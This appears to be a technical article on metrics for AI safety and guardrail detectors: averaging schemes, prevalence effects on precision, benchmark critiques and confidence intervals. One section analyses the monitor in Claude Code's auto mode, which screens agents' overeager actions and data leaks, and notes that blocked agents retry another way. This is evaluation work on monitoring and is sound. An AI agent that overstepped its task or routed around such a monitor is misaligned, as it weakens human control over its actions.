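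In macro recall, those ten conversations count for a third of the total. The detector found two of them, and this 20% drags the average down to 63%. Finding one more weapons conversation would add 3.3 percentage points to macro recall. To get the same improvement from harassment, the detector would have to find another 100 conversations. (Macro averages are also less stable for this reason, since a few items in a small category can move them a lot.)

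Weapons has the opposite effect on macro precision. Its precision of 100% raises the average from 77.5% for the other two categories to 85%, so the category in which the detector misses the most harm makes the detector look better. That 100% is based on only two flags. If one of them had been wrong, macro precision would have been 68%.

Micro and macro averages differ only when the categories have different denominators. Every category in the example has 100,000 decisions, so the micro and macro averages of decision accuracy are both 99.85%.

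### Two formulas for macro F1

The two values for macro F1 in the table come from averaging at different stages. The mean of the F1s calculates F1 for each category and then averages:

mean of F1s = (1/K) Σ 2 P_c R_c / (P_c + R_c) = (0.818 + 0.800 + 0.333) / 3 = 0.651

The F1 of the means averages precision and recall first and then combines the two averages:

F1 of means = 2 P̄ R̄ / (P̄ + R̄) = 2 × 0.850 × 0.633 / (0.850 + 0.633) = 0.726

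Here P̄ and R̄ are macro precision and macro recall. Researchers call both results "macro F1", as Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, point out. They also derive the gap between the two:

gap = 1 / (K Σ (P_c + R_c)) × Σ (P_a R_b − P_b R_a)² / ((P_a + R_a)(P_b + R_b))

The last sum runs over all ordered pairs of categories a and b. Each term is a square divided by a positive number, so the F1 of the means is never lower than the mean of the F1s. A pair of categories adds nothing to this gap if the ratio of precision to recall is the same in both. Harassment and self-harm have similar ratios, but for weapons precision is five times recall, so pairs that include weapons account for 99% of the gap of 0.075.

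The gap is largest when half the categories have near-perfect precision but almost no recall and the other half have the reverse. F1 is then close to zero in every category, but mean precision and mean recall are both about 0.5, so the F1 calculated from those means is also about 0.5. With an even number of categories, the gap can therefore approach 0.5. With an odd number, K, the limit is 0.5 − 1/(2K²), or 0.444 for three categories.

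Opitz and Burst give an example with two classes, here called "safe" and "harmful". A classifier labels 100 safe items and 100 harmful ones correctly but labels another 10,000 harmful items as safe, so it is right about 2% of the time. Its F1 is 0.02 for each class, so the mean of the F1s is also 0.02, but the F1 of the means is 0.505. If the same number of errors had been split evenly between the two classes, both formulas would have given 0.02.

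The F1 of the means thus rewards a detector that misses too much in some categories and flags too much in others. A change to the detector can also raise one score and lower the other. Suppose the developer lowers the threshold for self-harm so that the detector finds all 100 cases instead of 80, and false alarms in that category rise from 20 to 80. The F1 of the means rises from 0.726 to 0.733, but the mean of the F1s falls from 0.651 to 0.622.

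Opitz and Burst also tested classifiers that guessed at random on 1,000 data sets in which one class made up 95% of the items. These classifiers scored up to 0.56 with the F1 of the means and 0.41 with the mean of the F1s. Opitz and Burst recommend the mean of the F1s and ask researchers who prefer the other formula to at least say so.

Few researchers specify which formula they use for macro F1. Opitz later reviewed 42 overview papers for recent language-processing competitions, where macro F1 was the most common metric, and found that only 23.8% gave a formula. One team reported that it had developed its system using the mean of the F1s, unaware that the organisers ranked entries by the F1 of the means.

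### Adding or dropping the "safe" class

The detector in the worked example gives a separate yes or no for each category. Other detectors assign exactly one label to each item, and "safe" is one of the options. Every wrong label is then a false positive for the class that the detector chose and a false negative for the correct class. The total number of false positives equals the total number of false negatives, and both equal the number of errors. Micro precision, recall and F1 are therefore identical, and all three equal accuracy:

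correct / (correct + errors).

*Micro averages in multi-class classification* (2019), a post from the developers of the machine-learning toolkit Weka, calls this "somewhat surprising". In *Micro average in classification report*, a message to the scikit-learn mailing list, a user objects to seeing the same number under precision, recall and F1, because the layout suggests three separate calculations.

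The identity holds only if the average covers every class, including "safe". Suppose each conversation in the worked example belongs to at most one category, and the detector never mislabels one kind of harm as another. It then labels 98,570 safe conversations correctly, gives 320 safe ones a harmful label and labels 128 harmful ones as safe.

| Metric | Three harms only | Three harms and "safe" |
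|---|---|---|
| Micro precision | 0.754 | 0.996 |
| Micro recall | 0.885 | 0.996 |
| Micro F1 | 0.814 | 0.996 |
| Macro precision | 0.850 | 0.887 |
| Macro recall | 0.633 | 0.724 |
| Mean of F1s | 0.651 | 0.737 |

Adding "safe" as a fourth class turns true negatives into true positives of that class, which is so large that it dominates the micro averages. Micro F1 then equals accuracy. The detector scores 0.996, but a model that labels everything "safe" would score 0.989. The macro averages rise less, because "safe" counts for only a quarter of each, but mean F1 still gains nearly nine points without any change in the detector. scikit-learn lets the user choose which classes go into an average, so the same function run on the same predictions can produce either column.

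Including "safe" makes more sense in a test with only two classes, "safe" and "harmful". Macro recall is then the mean of two useful figures, the share of harmful items that the detector flags and the share of safe items that it does not flag. This is informedness, the measure that Powers recommends, on a different scale. A detector that flags everything or nothing has a macro recall of 0.5 and an informedness of zero.

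### Empty categories

Suppose the detector also looks for extremism, but the test contains no extremist conversations and the detector flags none as extremist. Precision and recall for extremism are both 0/0. The micro averages don't change, because the new category adds nothing to the sums. The macro averages depend on how the evaluator's software handles 0/0.

| Treatment of 0/0 | Macro precision | Macro recall | Mean of F1s |
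|---|---|---|---|
| Score it 0 | 0.638 | 0.475 | 0.488 |
| Score it 1 | 0.888 | 0.725 | 0.738 |
| Skip the category | 0.850 | 0.633 | 0.651 |

A test that contains no extremism can't measure how much extremism a detector catches, so the most defensible choice is to leave that category out of the average recall. Scoring it 0 would penalise the detector even though it missed nothing, and scoring it 1 would credit the detector with catching harm that the test didn't contain. If the category is left out, the evaluator has to say that the average covers three categories out of four.

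If the evaluator doesn't choose how to score a category that comes out as 0/0, the software applies its default. In scikit-learn the setting is called zero_division, and *sklearn.metrics.precision recall fscore support* lists four options for it. The default, "warn", scores the category 0 and prints a warning. The user can also set the score to 0 or 1 without a warning, or choose "nan" (not a number), which leaves the category out of the average. Opitz and Burst's definitions also score 0/0 as zero.

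Often only precision or only recall is undefined. If the detector had raised no weapons flags, precision for weapons would be 0/0, but recall would be 0/10, which is zero. Macro precision would be 0.517 if the evaluator scored 0/0 as zero, 0.775 if they skipped it and 0.850 if they scored it as one. The real detector's macro precision is also 0.850, so switching off weapons detection would not lower macro precision if 0/0 were scored as one. F1 is undefined only if a category has neither flags nor harmful units.

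The opposite case is a category with flags but no harmful units. A single false alarm for extremism would make precision 0/1 and F1 zero under every setting. This one mistake in 100,000 conversations would lower the mean of the F1s to 0.488, from 0.651 if the evaluator had been skipping empty categories, or from 0.738 if they had been scoring 0/0 as one.

Evaluators who write their own code can skip a category without knowing it. They often collect the category names from the flags and labels and loop over those. If no item is flagged or labeled as extremism, that category drops out of the average without a warning. When no item is labeled as extremism, the same loop averages a detector with a false alarm for extremism over four categories and a detector without one over three.

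Collecting category names only from the reference labels causes a worse error. If the detector had raised 200 false alarms for extremism, this loop would not count them, because extremism does not appear in the reference labels. Micro precision would still come out at 75.4%, but the correct figure would be 65.4%. Writing down the full list of categories before the test and looping over that list avoids this error.

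### What three guardrail benchmarks average

#### Risk categories in POLY-GUARD

Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 guardrail models on more than 100,000 items in *POLY-GUARD*, a benchmark also known as GuardSet-X. They drew more than 400 risk categories from the published policies of companies, regulators and professional bodies in eight domains, including finance, law and social media.

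F1 varied widely by category. On items based on Instagram's policies, the 19 models averaged 0.715 for hate speech but 0.273 for identity misrepresentation. Across the benchmark, the standard deviation of F1 between categories was generally above ten percentage points.

An average can also rise while a category gets worse. Kang and colleagues compared four generations of LlamaGuard, Meta's series of guardrail models, on 23 Instagram categories. Mean F1 rose from 0.294 in the first generation to 0.605 in the fourth, with the largest gains in categories that the early models had barely covered, such as misinformation, which rose from 0.045 to 0.692. But F1 for hate speech fell from 0.777 in the third generation to 0.734 in the fourth. Averaged over 23 categories, that drop lowers the mean by only 0.002. A platform that mainly needs to detect hate speech might be better off with the third generation,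 but it couldn't tell this from the average. Kang and colleagues recommend reporting common and emerging risks separately.

Averaging over domains produced a stranger result. The smaller version of LlamaGuard 3, with about one billion parameters, had a higher mean F1 than the version with eight billion (0.485 against 0.423). Kang and colleagues conclude that larger models aren't always better. However, the smaller model's results look very much like guessing. Precision follows from F1 and recall,

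P = F1 × R / (2R − F1),

and for the smaller model this gives between 48% and 50% in every domain. Kang and colleagues built the benchmark with a balance of safe and unsafe items, so a coin toss would also have a precision of about 50% and an F1 of about 0.5. The larger model performed very badly in some domains, such as code generation, where its recall was 7.5%. In cybersecurity, by contrast, it had an F1 of 0.816 and a precision of about 98%. A cybersecurity company that picked the model with the higher average would have picked the wrong one.

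#### Two classes in GuardEval

GuardEval is a data set from Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Perspective Benchmark and Moderation Model for Evaluating Safety and Adversarial Robustness*. The abstract describes 106 fine-grained categories and reports a macro F1 of 0.832 for the team's own detector, GGuard. The macro average covers only two classes, "safe" and "unsafe", although a reader could easily assume it covers all 106 categories. The test set has no labels for the fine-grained categories, so nobody can use it to measure how well GGuard detects any one of them.

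The paper's detailed results for prompts also give a macro F1 of 0.776, which differs from the figure in the abstract. The abstract's figure is closer to 0.828, the F1 for the unsafe class alone.

Machlovi and colleagues do publish results for each class, and those for chatbot responses show how much the "safe" class can matter.

| Responses | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 0.765 | 0.462 | 0.576 |
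| Safe | 0.827 | 0.948 | 0.883 |
| Macro | 0.796 | 0.705 | 0.729 |
| Micro | 0.817 | 0.817 | 0.817 |
| Support-weighted | 0.810 | 0.817 | 0.800 |

GGuard missed more than half of the unsafe responses, but every average is at least 0.70. The micro row is accuracy, 0.817. With recalls of 0.462 on unsafe responses and 0.948 on safe ones, that accuracy implies that about 27% of the responses were unsafe, so a detector that never flagged anything would have scored about 0.73. In the last row, the support-weighted F1 of 0.800 is lower than both precision and recall, as scikit-learn's warning says can happen.

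Averaging over the two classes also hides differences between groups of people. Machlovi and colleagues found that GGuard's false positive rate was 45 to 49 percentage points higher for content about Black or Muslim identities than for content about nonbinary gender, which they used as the baseline.

#### Three data sets in Artificial Analysis's comparison

Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* ranks detectors by their average F1 over three sets of prompts. The company, which compares AI models, partnered with NVIDIA on the work. NVIDIA's detectors are in the ranking, but Artificial Analysis says it conducted the analysis independently.

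| Data set | Prompts | Content |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest | 1,699 | synthetic and human-written prompts |
| ToxicChat | 5,083 | real user prompts, about 7% toxic |
| XSTest | 450 | hand-written prompts, 250 of them safe but alarming in their wording |

This is a macro average over data sets. Each data set's F1 counts for a third of the average, so ToxicChat doesn't dominate even though it has 70% of the prompts. That is reasonable for a general comparison, but ToxicChat is the only set drawn from real traffic. A company that runs an ordinary chatbot may want to give it more weight than XSTest, which has fewer than a tenth as many prompts and tests one particular kind of difficulty.

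The three scores are also on different scales, even when they are weighted equally. A detector that flags every prompt gets an F1 of 0.62 on XSTest but about 0.13 on ToxicChat, because harmful prompts are much rarer there. Differences between detectors on one set can therefore, in the average, outweigh differences on another.

Artificial Analysis also publishes recall and specificity because F1 doesn't distinguish misses from false alarms. It advises readers to check recall on the harms in their own field before the aggregate F1 for high-stakes uses such as medical tools.

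### Choosing an average

#### Micro averages and expected errors

A micro average suits someone who has to plan for the detector's errors. Micro precision estimates the chance that the next flag in a moderator's queue is correct, whatever its category. Micro recall estimates the share of all harmful labels that the detector will catch. Both estimates depend on the test having the same mix of categories as real use. Planted items can distort the test's mix.

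A detector can fail completely at a rare harm without any visible effect on the micro average. A developer who tunes the detector for micro F1 will mostly be tuning it for harassment.

#### Macro averages and equal concern

A macro average suits an evaluator who cares equally about each kind of harm, or who can't predict how common each kind will be. Opitz describes macro recall as the chance that the detector catches a harmful item chosen by picking a category at random, then picking a harmful item at random from that category.

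However, treating every category equally makes the result depend on how the evaluator defines the categories. If the evaluator split harassment into insults, threats, stalking, bullying and slurs, with a recall of 90% for each, macro recall would rise from 63% to 79%. The detector and the conversations would be the same, but harassment would now supply five of the seven categories. Merging categories can change the average just as much.

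A plain mean also lets good results in one category make up for bad ones in another. Opitz suggests using the geometric mean instead if the detector has to work well in every category, and also considers the harmonic mean. Both give more weight to low values. In the worked example, the plain mean of the three recalls is 0.63, the geometric mean is 0.52 and the harmonic mean is 0.41.

The choice of average can affect which system wins. Opitz re-examined a 2017 competition that ranked systems by macro recall on sorting tweets into three sentiment classes. One of the two joint winners had recalls of 87.8%, 51.4% and 65.2%. The fifth-placed system had much more even recalls of 69.8%, 64.0% and 66.8%. It scores higher than that winner on the harmonic mean of the three recalls, with 66.8% against 65.0%.

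#### Weights based on cost

Evaluators can also choose the weights themselves, according to how much damage each error does. Suppose a missed self-harm conversation is 10 times as bad as a missed harassment conversation, and a missed weapons conversation is 100 times as bad. Recall weighted by cost is then

(900 × 1 + 80 × 10 + 2 × 100) / (1,000 × 1 + 100 × 10 + 10 × 100) = 1,900 / 3,000 = 63.3%.

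This equals the macro recall, because the weight on each miss here is inversely proportional to the number of harmful conversations in its category. Micro recall gives every miss equal weight. So an evaluator who reports either average has assumed something about how bad different misses are. The assumption behind macro recall is odd, because it treats a harm as more serious when it is rarer in the test. If the evaluator thought a missed weapons conversation was 1,000 times as bad as a missed harassment conversation, the weighted recall would be 31%.

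False alarms can be given penalties too, and F1 can then be higher for the threshold with the larger total penalty. Suppose a false alarm carries half the penalty of a missed harassment conversation, and the penalties for misses are still 1, 10 and 100. The detector's errors then have a total penalty of 1,260. The developer lowers the threshold for weapons, and the detector now finds eight of the ten weapons conversations and raises 32 false alarms.

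| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Micro F1 | 0.814 | 0.807 |
| Mean of F1s | 0.651 | 0.646 |
| F1 of means | 0.726 | 0.686 |
| Total cost of errors | 1,260 | 676 |

The change removes almost half of the cost but lowers all three versions of F1, so a developer who relied on any of them would have rejected it.

The obvious objection to weighting errors by harm is that nobody knows the right weights. People will disagree about whether a missed weapons conversation is 100 or 1,000 times as bad as a missed insult, and a vendor could pick the weights that make its product look best. An evaluator can make that harder by fixing the weights before the test, and can calculate the result for several plausible sets of weights to see whether the ranking changes.

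#### Publishing the table

The disagreement about weights is a good reason to publish the counts for each category. With TP, FP and FN for harassment, self-harm and weapons, a reader can calculate every average of precision, recall and F1 described here and apply their own weights. They couldn't tell from a macro recall of 63% alone that the detector misses eight in ten weapons conversations.

Opitz recommends giving recall for each class when there are few, and the variance between classes when there are many. For a benchmark like POLY-GUARD, with hundreds of categories, the evaluator could put the full table in a data file and print the categories with the lowest recall next to the average. An average still helps readers compare detectors quickly if they know how the evaluator calculated it. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) lists the class counts and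 the aggregation rule among the details researchers must state.

Scikit-learn's precision and recall function returns separate scores for each class by default. In version 1.12, the default is due to change to the scores for a single positive class, so developers who want the per-class table may soon have to ask for it explicitly.

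## Why precision changes with how common harm is

A full table of counts lets readers choose their own average, but any precision they calculate from it depends on the share of harmful items in the test. In the worked example, 1% of conversations contain harassment. If the operator moves the detector to a service where the share is 0.1%, it may still catch 90% of the harassment and flag 0.303% of the harmless conversations, but its precision would fall from 75% to 23%.

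### From two rates to precision

Precision follows from recall (r), the false positive rate (f) and prevalence (π), which is the share of all units that are harmful. Out of N units, πN are harmful. The detector flags a fraction r of these, which gives rπN true positives. The other (1 − π)N units are harmless, and the detector flags a fraction f of them, which gives f(1 − π)N false positives. Dividing the true positives by all flags cancels N:

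precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π)).

With r = 0.90 and f = 0.303%, the harassment detector gets these results.

| Share of conversations with harassment | Correct flags per 100,000 | False alarms per 100,000 | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45,000 | 152 | 99.7% | 0.946 |
| 10% | 9,000 | 273 | 97.1% | 0.934 |
| 1% | 900 | 300 | 75% | 0.818 |
| 0.1% | 90 | 303 | 22.9% | 0.365 |
| 0.01% | 9 | 303 | 2.9% | 0.056 |

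Once harassment is rare, making it rarer hardly changes the number of false alarms, because nearly every conversation is already harmless. But each row below the 10% row has only a tenth as many correct flags as the row above it.

The calculation is easier to do by hand with odds. A flag multiplies the odds that a conversation contains harassment by r/f, which is 297 for this detector. At 1% prevalence the odds start at 1 to 99, so a flag raises them to 297 to 99, or 3 to 1, which is a precision of 75%. At a prevalence of about 0.34% the odds start at 1 to 297, so a flag raises them to 1 to 1 and half the flags are wrong.

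F1 also falls, because it includes precision, but the drop is easy to miss in test sets where harm is common. *Prevalence Threshold and bounds in the Accuracy of Binary Classification Systems* (2021) examines the prevalence below which precision starts to fall steeply. For the harassment detector, that is about 5.5%. Above that, F1 stays between 0.92 and 0.95, so an evaluator who tried test sets with 10%, 30% and 50% harm would conclude that F1 is stable.

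### Axelsson's security officer

For security detectors, the argument goes back to *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000). The base-rate fallacy is ignoring how common a condition is when interpreting a positive test. Axelsson imagined a small computer installation that writes a million log records and suffers two intrusions a day. Each intrusion leaves traces in ten records, so only 20 records in a million, or 0.002%, belong to an intrusion.

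At that prevalence, a detector that catches every intrusion and raises a false alarm on one in 100,000 harmless records has a precision of about 66%. If it catches only 70% of intrusions, precision is still 58%. But if the false positive rate rises to one in 1,000, precision drops to 2% even with perfect recall. Axelsson concluded that the main limit on such a system is how well it suppresses false alarms, and that evaluators should compare false alarms with the number of intrusions they expect to detect.

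Axelsson also considered the security officer who has to respond to the alarms. Research on operators in settings such as power stations and paper mills suggested to him that most people would lose faith in an alarm well before half its warnings were false. Nobody had tested this for intrusion detection, and his figure of two intrusions a day was also an assumption. However, several of the detectors whose published results he reviewed had false positive rates 10 to 1,000 times higher than his scenario allowed, so that figure would have to be very wrong for them to be precise enough.

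### Do the two rates carry over?

The formula is exact for the data that supplied r, f and π. An evaluator who changes only π assumes that the detector would have the same recall and false positive rate in the new population.

Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, tested this on financial data. Their detector looked for economic announcements by scanning stock-index futures prices for sudden jumps. They ran it on three sets of dates and checked its flags against an official record of announcements.

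| Dates searched | Share with an announcement | Flags | Correct flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve meeting calendar | 100% | 126 | 126 | 100% |
| First Friday of each month | 82% | 122 | 111 | 91.0% |
| Business days 6 to 16 of each month | 10.5% | 596 | 109 | 18.3% |

Averaging the first two precisions gives an estimate of 95.5% for the business days. The formula gives 17.7%, close to the measured 18.3%, partly because it uses the detector's actual recall on those days, about 66%. With the detector's 90% recall on the Federal Reserve dates, the formula would have given 22.6%, still far closer to the measured precision than 95.5%. The Federal Reserve dates couldn't have supplied a false positive rate, because every one of them had an announcement.

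For safety detectors, the assumption often fails because the harmless test items are too easy. Suppose nine in ten harmless conversations are routine and the rest are heated arguments. The harassment detector flags 0.1% of the routine ones and about 2.1% of the arguments, which gives the usual overall false positive rate of 0.303%. An evaluator who tested only routine harmless items would measure 0.1% and predict a precision of 90% at 1% prevalence, but the operator would get 75%.

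Recall can change too, especially if people are trying to evade the detector. Axelsson reports that in tests for DARPA, the US defence research agency, detection rates fell sharply on new types of attack. False positive rates didn't rise similarly, and he suspected this was because the testers had varied the attacks but not the harmless traffic. If evasion halved the harassment detector's recall to 45%, precision at 1% prevalence would fall to 60%.

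A detector's recall can also change without any attacker if the mix of harms changes. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) compared 14 detectors. One of them, EthicalEye, caught 92% of profanity but only 19% of violent content. Its recall on a gaming forum where most of the harm is profanity would be a poor guide to its recall on a service where people plan attacks.

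Recall and the false positive rate may even depend directly on prevalence. Some operators rescale a detector's scores to fit a recent pool of items. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) notes that if the new pool contains more harmful items than the old one, rescaling lowers both rates. The detector then misses a larger share of harmful items when they are more common.

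### What auto mode's rates imply

Anthropic reported that the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode had a false positive rate of 0.4% on real tool calls (f = 0.004) and missed 17% of a separate set of overeager actions (r = 0.83). With these values, precision depends on what fraction of the calls reaching the classifier are dangerous. The table also gives results for other plausible rates.

| Rates used | 1 call in 100 dangerous | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
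|---|---|---|---|
| Full pipeline: 17% missed, 0.4% false positives | 68% | 17% | 2% |
| Miss rate from synthetic data leaks: 5.7% | 70% | 19% | 2% |
| False positive rate of 0.8% | 51% | 9% | 1% |
| First stage alone: 6.6% missed, 8.5% false positives | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |

Replacing the 17% miss rate with 5.7% barely changes precision, but doubling the false positive rate changes it much more. That doubling could be necessary because Anthropic's 10,000 calls may include many that never went to the classifier. The last row shows the effect of the classifier's second stage, which raises precision from about 1% to 17% if one call in 1,000 is dangerous.

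None of these percentages is auto mode's actual precision, because Anthropic hasn't published the share of calls that are dangerous. Adding up the test counts doesn't give the actual precision either, because the result depends on the sizes of the test sets, and Anthropic chose how many synthetic leaks to generate. The pipeline caught about 43 of the 52 overeager actions and wrongly blocked about 40 real calls, which would suggest a precision of 52%. Including the 943 synthetic leaks it caught out of 1,000 raises this to 96%. With only 100 leaks and the same catch rate, it would have been 77%.

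Users' decisions don't reveal the prevalence either. Anthropic reports that people using manual approval reject 3% of permission prompts, but they may reject a harmless command because they want something done differently. They may also approve dangerous commands, as most of Anthropic's paid testers did. The August figures for auto mode didn't include a false positive rate, so readers can't estimate precision even by assuming a prevalence.

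Low precision would be less damaging here than for Axelsson's security officer. When auto mode blocks an action, it tells the agent, which usually finds another way to do the task. Anthropic says a false positive leads to a single retry. If a person had to investigate every block, a precision of 17% would mean about five wasted investigations for each useful one.

### A benchmark with 35,938 safe items

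Harsh and colleagues tested their 14 detectors on 79,331 items, of which 54.7% are harmful, a far larger share than most operators would see. The 35,938 safe items all come from RealToxicityPrompts, one of the four source data sets. After filtering, the other three contain only harmful items, so a detector can't raise a false alarm on them. MetaHateBERT therefore had 100% precision on one of these sets, HarmBench, even though it found only two of the 103 items.

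The all-harmful sets also raise overall precision. Qwen Guard's precision was 60.5% on RealToxicityPrompts and 68.8% on the full benchmark, with the same roughly 16,500 false alarms in both.

Harsh and colleagues don't list false positive rates, but rearranging the precision formula gives them:

f = r × π/(1 − π) × (1 − precision)/precision.

The rates below come from the paper's table of recall and precision, because its charts of the four outcomes conflict with its accuracy figures. Those charts imply different rates from the table for every model except Qwen Guard. The last two columns apply each detector's rates to a service where 1% of items are harmful.

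| Detector | Recall | False positive rate | Precision, benchmark | F1, benchmark | Precision at 1% | F1 at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Safety | 77.3% | 31.2% | 74.9% | 0.761 | 2.4% | 0.047 |
| Qwen Guard | 84.0% | 46.0% | 68.8% | 0.756 | 1.8% | 0.035 |
| ShieldGemma | 45.5% | 11.9% | 82.2% | 0.586 | 3.7% | 0.069 |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard | 24.9% | 7.2% | 80.7% | 0.380 | 3.4% | 0.059 |

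By F1, Qwen Guard ranks second of 14 on the benchmark but eleventh at 1% prevalence. ShieldGemma moves from tenth to first and GPT-OSS Safeguard from thirteenth to second. Harsh and colleagues rank by recall, which doesn't depend on prevalence, and argue that missing harm is worse than a false alarm. But recall doesn't count false alarms, and Qwen Guard flagged 46% of the safe items.

The best setting for a single detector can also change with prevalence. Qwen Guard labels items "safe", "unsafe" or "controversial", and Harsh and colleagues count "controversial" as a flag. They justify this partly by the gain in F1, from 0.613 to 0.756. If only "unsafe" counts as a flag, recall is 46.8% but the false positive rate is only 6.9%, so at 1% prevalence this stricter setting has the higher F1, 0.113 against 0.035. It also has higher recall and a lower false positive rate than ShieldGemma and GPT-OSS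 Safeguard.

The precisions of 2% to 4% don't predict how precise the detectors would be on an ordinary chatbot, because the benchmark's safe items are unusually hard. Harsh and colleagues called a RealToxicityPrompts item harmful if its highest automated toxicity score was above 0.5. About 79% of the items they counted as safe scored between 0.3 and 0.5. Most real users write blander messages, so all these detectors should raise fewer false alarms on them.

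Harsh and colleagues also raised the cut-off for a harmful label from 0.3 to 0.7, which lowered the harmful share from 90.6% to 24.4%. Qwen Guard flagged the same 53,000 or so items throughout, but its precision fell from 96.5% to 33.8%. Its F1 fell from 0.819 to 0.494, which took it from first place to tenth, and Granite Guardian became first. The paper describes the rankings as stable, which holds for the top three by recall but not for the F1 ranking.

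The higher cut-off reclassified borderline items as safe, so Qwen Guard's false positive rate rose as well, from 25% to 58%. To separate the two effects, we can hold its recall and false positive rate at their values for the 0.5 cut-off and change only the prevalence. The formula then gives a fall in precision from 95% to 37%, so prevalence accounts for most of the observed drop.

A balanced test can also mislead readers about whether detectors flag too much or too little. Kang and colleagues generated safe and unsafe items in pairs for POLY-GUARD. On its social media items, average precision was 0.701 and average recall was 0.479, and they conclude that the detectors avoid false alarms but miss more harm as a result. Precision is higher than recall whenever there are fewer false alarms than misses, which depends on the share of items that are unsafe. The two averages imply a false positive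 rate of roughly 20%. With the same recall and false positive rate at 1% prevalence, precision would be about 2%, and the same comparison would suggest that the detectors flag far too much.

### Correcting for prevalence

#### Reporting the two rates with a stated prevalence

An evaluator can publish recall and the false positive rate, then give precision at each prevalence that a user of the detector might plausibly face. Readers who know how common harm is on their own service can then find the precision that applies to it. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) treats prevalence this way, as a parameter separate from the share of positives in the test set.

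A random sample of labeled traffic gives an estimate. The share of items that the detector flags seems to offer a cheaper one, because flag rate = rπ + f(1 − π), and therefore

π = (flag rate − f) / (r − f).

For harassment, a flag rate of 1.2% gives the correct prevalence of 1%. If the false positive rate doubles after a software update, the flag rate rises to 1.5%, and an operator who still uses the old false positive rate would conclude that harassment had increased by a third. As *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* points out, someone who sees only the flag rate can't tell a change in false positives from a change in prevalence.

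#### Reweighting the test set

Another option is to count each false alarm more heavily, as if the test had contained as many harmless items as real traffic does. If π_t is the test's prevalence and π the target, each false alarm gets the weight

w = π_t(1 − π) / (π(1 − π_t)),

and precision becomes TP / (TP + w × FP). *Master your Metrics with Calibration* (2019) calls this calibrated precision. The same weight works for F1, and *Steering LLMs?* (2026) uses it to make F1 scores independent of the test's own mix.

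Suppose the harassment detector is tested on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless conversations. It should make about 900 correct flags and three false alarms, an unweighted precision of 99.7%. For a target prevalence of 1%, w is 99, so calibrated precision is 900/(900 + 297), or 75%. The weight also magnifies chance variation in the number of false alarms. Two false alarms would give 82%, and five would give 65%. A test meant for reweighting therefore needs many more harmless items than harmful ones.

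Reweighting to the same prevalence also makes categories easier to compare. Opitz shows that macro precision changes with the class mix and suggests calculating it as if all classes were equally common. In the worked example, precision is 75% for harassment, which makes up 1% of conversations, and 80% for self-harm, which makes up 0.1%. If self-harm also made up 1%, its precision would be 97.6%, because the detector raises far fewer false alarms for self-harm than for harassment.

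The area under the precision-recall curve also depends on how common harm is. In a simulation in *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026), lowering prevalence from 50% to 1% left the ROC area unchanged but changed average precision, a common way of calculating the precision-recall area. The expected average precision of a random ranking fell from 0.512 to 0.011. The differences between the precision-recall areas OpenAI published for its moderation categories may therefore partly reflect how common each harm was in the test.

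Weighting can correct the proportions of different kinds of items in a test, but only for kinds the test includes. If heated arguments are underrepresented among the harmless items, the evaluator can give them extra weight, but if there are none, the evaluator can't use the test to measure how often the detector flags them.

#### Measuring precision on live flags

An operator whose detector is already running can estimate precision without the formula. Wei and colleagues recommend labeling a random sample of what the system flagged, which gives an estimate at the service's real prevalence. When precision is around 75%, about 290 labels give an estimate within five percentage points, however rare the harm is. Before launch, a developer can get the same kind of sample by running the detector on real traffic without acting on its flags.

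The measured precision applies only to the period the sample covers. If harassment doubled from 1% to 2% of conversations, precision would rise from 75% to 86% even if the detector did not improve.

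## Small counts and wrong labels

Labeling a few hundred live flags gives a good estimate of precision, but some categories never produce that many. In the worked example, the detector's weapons precision of 100% is based on two flags, and its recall of 20% on ten conversations. Both figures are exact for that batch because reviewers labeled every conversation, but the counts are too small to predict how well the detector will do on other batches. Wrong labels could also outnumber the ten real cases.

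### Wilson and exact intervals

A confidence interval is the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with a count. The usual textbook formula takes the measured share p̂ of n items and goes 1.96 standard errors either way:

p̂ ± 1.96 × √[p̂(1 − p̂)/n].

The 95% normal-approximation interval fails for small counts. For a recall of 2 out of 10, it runs from −5% to 45%, although recall can't be negative. For a precision of 2 out of 2, the standard error is zero, so the interval is 100% to 100%, but two correct flags don't prove that the detector never raises a false alarm.

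The Wilson interval avoids this by calculating the standard error from each possible true rate p instead of the measured share. It contains every p for which

|p̂ − p| ≤ z√[p(1 − p)/n],

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Solving for p gives the two limits:

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

The exact (Clopper-Pearson) interval comes directly from binomial probabilities. If a detector catches 2 out of 10, the lower limit is the true rate at which it would have a 2.5% chance of catching two or more, and the upper limit is the rate at which it would have a 2.5% chance of catching two or fewer.

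| Figure | Count | Measured | Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment recall | 900 of 1,000 | 90% | 88% to 92% | 88% to 92% |
| Self-harm recall | 80 of 100 | 80% | 71% to 87% | 71% to 87% |
| Weapons recall | 2 of 10 | 20% | 6% to 51% | 3% to 56% |
| Weapons precision | 2 of 2 | 100% | 34% to 100% | 16% to 100% |

The exact method guarantees that at least 95% of its intervals contain the true rate, which makes them wider than necessary in most cases. Wilson intervals contain the true rate about 95% of the time on average, but less often when the true rate has certain values. Wilson is a good default, while the exact method suits safety claims where false confidence would do more harm than a wide interval.

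Lovell, Capra and colleagues (2022), in *Never Mind the Metrics—What About the Uncertainty?*, warn that a large test set can still contain too few items of a rare class. They work out the full distribution of results a detector might get on new data. If we assume every recall value was equally likely before the test, their approach gives the weapons detector a 12% chance of catching none of the next ten weapons conversations and a 14% chance of catching at least five.

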